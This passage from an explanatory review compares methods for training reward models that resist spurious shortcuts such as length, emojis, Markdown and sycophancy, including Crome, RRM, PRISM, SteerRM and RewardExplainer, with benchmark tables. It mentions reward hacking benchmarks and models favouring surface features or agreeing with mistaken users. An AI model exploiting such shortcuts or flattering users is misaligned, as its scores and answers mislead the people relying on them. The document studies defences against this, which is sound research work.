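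The emoji task used real responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the safe response was always the correct choice. The researchers inserted more emojis into the safe response during training and usually fewer during testing. With 500 ties, selection by margin reached 68.4% on the reversed test, compared with 59.3% for random selection. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%, and 300 ties selected by margin did better than 750 selected at random.

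The candidates came from known transformations, such as deleting every emoji from a response, so someone had already identified the shortcut before selection began. Ranking by margin can find the most useful ties in a pool, but it cannot correct a preference for a feature that doesn't vary within any of those ties.

### A language model's account of quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe quality instead of describing shortcuts. Their method, Crome, creates training pairs in four steps:

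1. A language model lists the attributes that matter for quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a response to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response.
3. A program attaches some pairs to an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about go into the final training set.

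As in RRM, the last step selects pairs based on a model's error on them, and the way each pair was constructed determines its label. The final model trains on both the selected pairs and the original ones.

In an idealized setting, Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts, which would make a complete list of shortcuts unnecessary. The proof assumes that a rewrite changes one quality attribute and leaves the shortcuts alone, but they acknowledge that real rewrites often change both. Clearing up a vague answer usually makes it longer, so the new pair repeats the old correlation between length and quality. The ties should counteract this, and every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without them.

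Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and ordinary reward models on the same UltraFeedback data, so their results can be compared directly. A pairwise model reads both responses together and picks one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each separately. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and type | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
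| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome has the highest average in every row. Much of its lead over RRM comes from the Safety category, where it is 6 to 12 points ahead. On Chat-Hard, where surface features probably mislead most, Crome beats RRM in three rows and loses in three. The averages are therefore stronger evidence that Crome improves the reward model overall than that it weakens the shortcut. A test with reworded inputs gives more specific evidence about the shortcut. With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, Crome was the most accurate method on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

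Crome also outperformed the ordinary reward model at selecting responses. When each model chose from 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties.

Crome depends on the language model correctly identifying what makes an answer good. If the language model treats a confident tone as part of clarity, Crome will train the reward model to favour confidence. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B lowered the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model's score from 87.8% to 85.2%, which was still higher than RRM's.

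### Methods that need the shortcut's name

PRISM, a method from Ye and colleagues, penalizes correlation between the score and listed features. "Group" has a different meaning here than in group DRO. In PRISM, it has its mathematical sense of a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as making a response longer or changing its tone. A reward is group-invariant if these transformations leave it unchanged. PRISM does not divide the data into subsets or look for the worst one.

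A program measures length and word variety, and GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 10 for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The method treats all of these as shortcuts and assumes that none is part of a response's quality. Helpfulness is an odd choice, because it is much of what a reward model for an assistant should measure. The penalties have small weights, at most 0.1, which may limit the damage when the assumption fails.

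With Llama-3 8B as the base model, PRISM averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. The PRISM paper also lists RRM at 84.2%, but with a different base model, Gemma-2-9b-it, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, leave the reward model's weights unchanged and edit its internal state while it scores a response. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning; one responds to the asterisks around bold text. SteerRM works in three steps:

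1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses in two versions, one with Markdown and one with the same words as plain text.
2. A program finds the ten features that respond more strongly to Markdown, and do so most consistently.
3. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the program sets those ten features to zero.

Most of the Markdown features were in the network's first few layers. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, RM-Bench accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. PRISM also has RM-Bench results with the same base model, but with different training data.

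| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 41.6 |
| The same model with SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 27.4 |
| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 43.7 |

By the same estimate used for DynaCF and patterning, SteerRM reduced the Skywork model's style preference from 0.64 to 0.41 and left its average judgement of content unchanged at 0.58. A method that removes only a shortcut should have this effect.

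PRISM's large gap is surprising, because Ye and colleagues report almost no correlation between its scores and length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Formatting is not on PRISM's list, so the model may still favour it. Correlations pooled across prompts can also hide a bias within prompts, as with the length correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested. The figures need some caution because PRISM's four domain scores average 73.1% and its three splits average 71.3%, although the two averages should agree on this benchmark.

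SteerRM assumes that the features it removes serve only the shortcut. Sun and colleagues tested this indirectly by taking the features found in the Skywork model and removing them from Tulu, another reward model built on the same base model. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal. This overcorrected for the shortcut, since Tulu then did better on Hard than on Easy. The drop on Normal means that it also became worse at judging content. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may use the same features to assess clarity and structure.

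A cruder edit subtracts the average difference between the formatted and plain versions from the internal state. It lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60% on all six models, so separating the features first was essential. The approach also worked in a small test on politeness, where the researchers again knew which feature to vary. Sycophancy would be harder, because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without causing other damage.

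### New labels where the data are ambiguous

Another option is to ask annotators about the pairs that would reveal the intended goal. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study reward confusion, which occurs when correlations in a fixed dataset keep a reward model from identifying that goal. Their method uses the model's uncertainty to choose which pairs to label next, a form of active learning. It also uses transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, so one new label can inform several comparisons. They report that the method reduces reward confusion on a small benchmark they built for the purpose.

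New labels can resolve an ambiguity that reanalysing the old ones cannot. If correctness and length both predict the existing labels, a developer can request judgements on two versions of the same answer that differ only in length. But active learning will select such a pair only if the model is uncertain about it, and a reward model that has learned to rely on length will confidently prefer the longer version. The new annotators must also apply the intended standard, because their labels will confirm the shortcut if they favour length as much as the first group did.

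### Error sets as a source of candidates

Tie training, Crome and RRM already offer part of what made label-free methods attractive, since none of them strictly requires a list of shortcuts. Just-train-twice has apparently not been tested on reward models, so how it would compare is unknown. Its error set may be more useful for finding shortcuts than for setting training weights.

A developer would train a limited reward model, collect its mistakes and compare them with the pairs it got right. The developer could then inspect the features that distinguish the two sets. In the earlier example based on the Qwen2.5-7B reward model of Zhao and colleagues, the chosen response was the shorter one in 60% of the errors and 32% of the other pairs. Someone who read 100 pairs from each set would expect to see a difference of 28 points, about four times the standard error.

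Faults that are serious in training matter less when a person inspects the pairs. A mislabelled pair wastes the reader's time but does not receive five times the normal weight, and there is no upweight factor to tune. Most importantly, a person can recognize when the distinguishing feature is a real part of quality and the labels are wrong.

JTT's error sets suggest when this would work. On Waterbirds, about 46% of the images in the error set showed a bird on the "wrong" background, compared with 5% of the training data, so anyone looking through the set would notice the pattern. On MultiNLI, only about 2% of the error set came from the worst-performing group, and a reader could easily miss the pattern.

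Research on explaining reward models offers a way to test the candidates. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two responses scored by a reward model and propose which feature caused the difference in scores. The method does not use error sets. To check a proposal, another model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Proposals that pass become preferred examples in a further round of training for the explainer.

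For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half of the proposals still failed, so a plausible explanation needs testing before use. He et al. then select the features that seem unrelated to quality, insert them into rejected responses and train the reward model on the resulting pairs. They report better results on reward hacking benchmarks and largely unchanged general accuracy.

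The two approaches could complement each other. On an error-set pair, the reward model's preference contradicts the label, so an explanation of that preference is more likely to involve a shortcut than an explanation of its preference on a random pair. The rewriting test could then check whether the feature named in the explanation changes the score. The test could not show that the feature is a shortcut, since adding a correct fact to an answer should also raise its score. A person would have to judge that, and could then write ties or opposed pairs for the feature.

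Inspecting the error set would still miss persuasive wrong answers that the annotators preferred and the model also scores higher. To find them, someone has to recheck the answers, starting with pairs that the model ranks confidently and in agreement with the labels.
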